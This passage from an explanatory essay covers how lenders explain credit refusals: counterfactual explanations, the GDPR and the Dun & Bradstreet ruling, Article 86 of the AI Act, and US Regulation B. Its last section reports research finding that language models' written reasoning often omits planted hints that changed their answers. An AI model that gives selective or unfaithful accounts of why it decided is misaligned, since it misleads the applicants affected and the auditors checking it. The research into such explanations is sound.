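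The third remedy is to show several explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggested that a varied set of changes may help people more than the single closest change, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* recommends combining several good methods to produce such a set. Ana could then choose the change that suits her without telling the bank why.

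Lenders may object that this reveals too much. Barocas and colleagues warn that a large and varied enough set of explanations will disclose the whole model. Two explanations are enough to disclose the bank's rule. If Ana learns that she needs either a clean record or both a good income and little debt, and assumes that fixing a problem never counts against her, she knows the entire rule. A second explanation would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of inputs, so the objection is weaker for models that applicants find harder to understand.

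### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues wrote that only the EU's Court of Justice could settle what that phrase meant.

The Court did so in part on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims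 the information is a trade secret, it has to submit it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' rights.

Under this judgment, the bank can't justify refusing Ana with reasons unconnected to what its model did. But it still chooses which differences in her data to mention, so it could cite either of her two smallest changes.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, and the Article doesn't specify how to choose the main elements.

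Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Because Article 86 depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, an applicant whom a bank refuses before those duties apply may not yet be able to rely on it.

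American law is more specific about the causes themselves. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give its actual reasons, state them specifically, and include every principal one. According to Barocas and colleagues, notices in practice give no more than four reasons, in phrases such as "length of employment", and the lender doesn't have to say whether the figure was too high or too low.

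The regulation doesn't define a principal reason precisely. According to Barocas and colleagues (2019), the official guidance suggests two ways to find one. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. These comparisons are different, like the rows in Ana's table. If most of the bank's applicants have low incomes but few of those who just qualify do, Ana's income would stand out under the first method but not the second.

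Neither method identifies what would have changed the decision, so a lender could follow the guidance and still not tell Ana how to get a loan. Barocas and colleagues see a reason for this, because a counterfactual explanation shows people what they can do next, while a principal reason shows them what counted most against them, even if they can't change it. Someone refused a loan because of her race needs to know that race was the reason, and a method that searches for easy changes might leave that out.

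All three laws let the lender make the initial choice of causes. American law limits that choice most explicitly by forbidding the lender to omit a principal reason, and Ana could argue that her debt was a principal reason.

### When the system explains itself

Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a language model that reads Ana's application, refuses it and writes the letter. The system is now its own explainer, so no separate program picks a comparison or a distance measure. People still influence the choice of causes. The developer's training affects which kinds of reasons the model tends to write, and the bank can instruct the model to give no more than two reasons.

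Researchers test the reasons a model gives by adding something to a prompt that changes its answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested a particular answer. These changes reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

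Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what led to the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

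In 75% and 61% of these cases, therefore, the models left out a factor that had changed their answer. The reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length does not indicate honesty.

These percentages apply only to cases in which a planted hint worked. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used no planted hints. It tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for cases in which a model consistently gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a hidden factor that affected both answers without making them contradict each other.

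METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also found in 2025 that when a hint was complicated enough for a model to need written steps to use it, the steps nearly always revealed it. This is reassuring about plans that take a lot of working out, but less so about loan decisions, because an applicant's name can influence a model without any written steps. Newer models have since replaced all of those in these studies, so the rates may be different for a model that a bank would use today.

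An omission of this kind doesn't show that the stated reasons are false. Suppose the language model's explanation for refusing Ana cites her missed payment but omits that her name also affected the decision. The explanation is true but selective if the model would have approved her with a clean record, and false if payment records never affect its decisions about anyone. The experiments with hints can't distinguish these cases because they vary only the hint. Researchers would also have to vary the stated reason, in Ana's file and in many others.

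False and selective explanations need different checks. An auditor can find false causes by testing each cause the letter mentions. That would not have exposed Bob, because everything he told Alice was true. To find what he left out, an auditor would have had to think of gender without help from the letter, and then test it.
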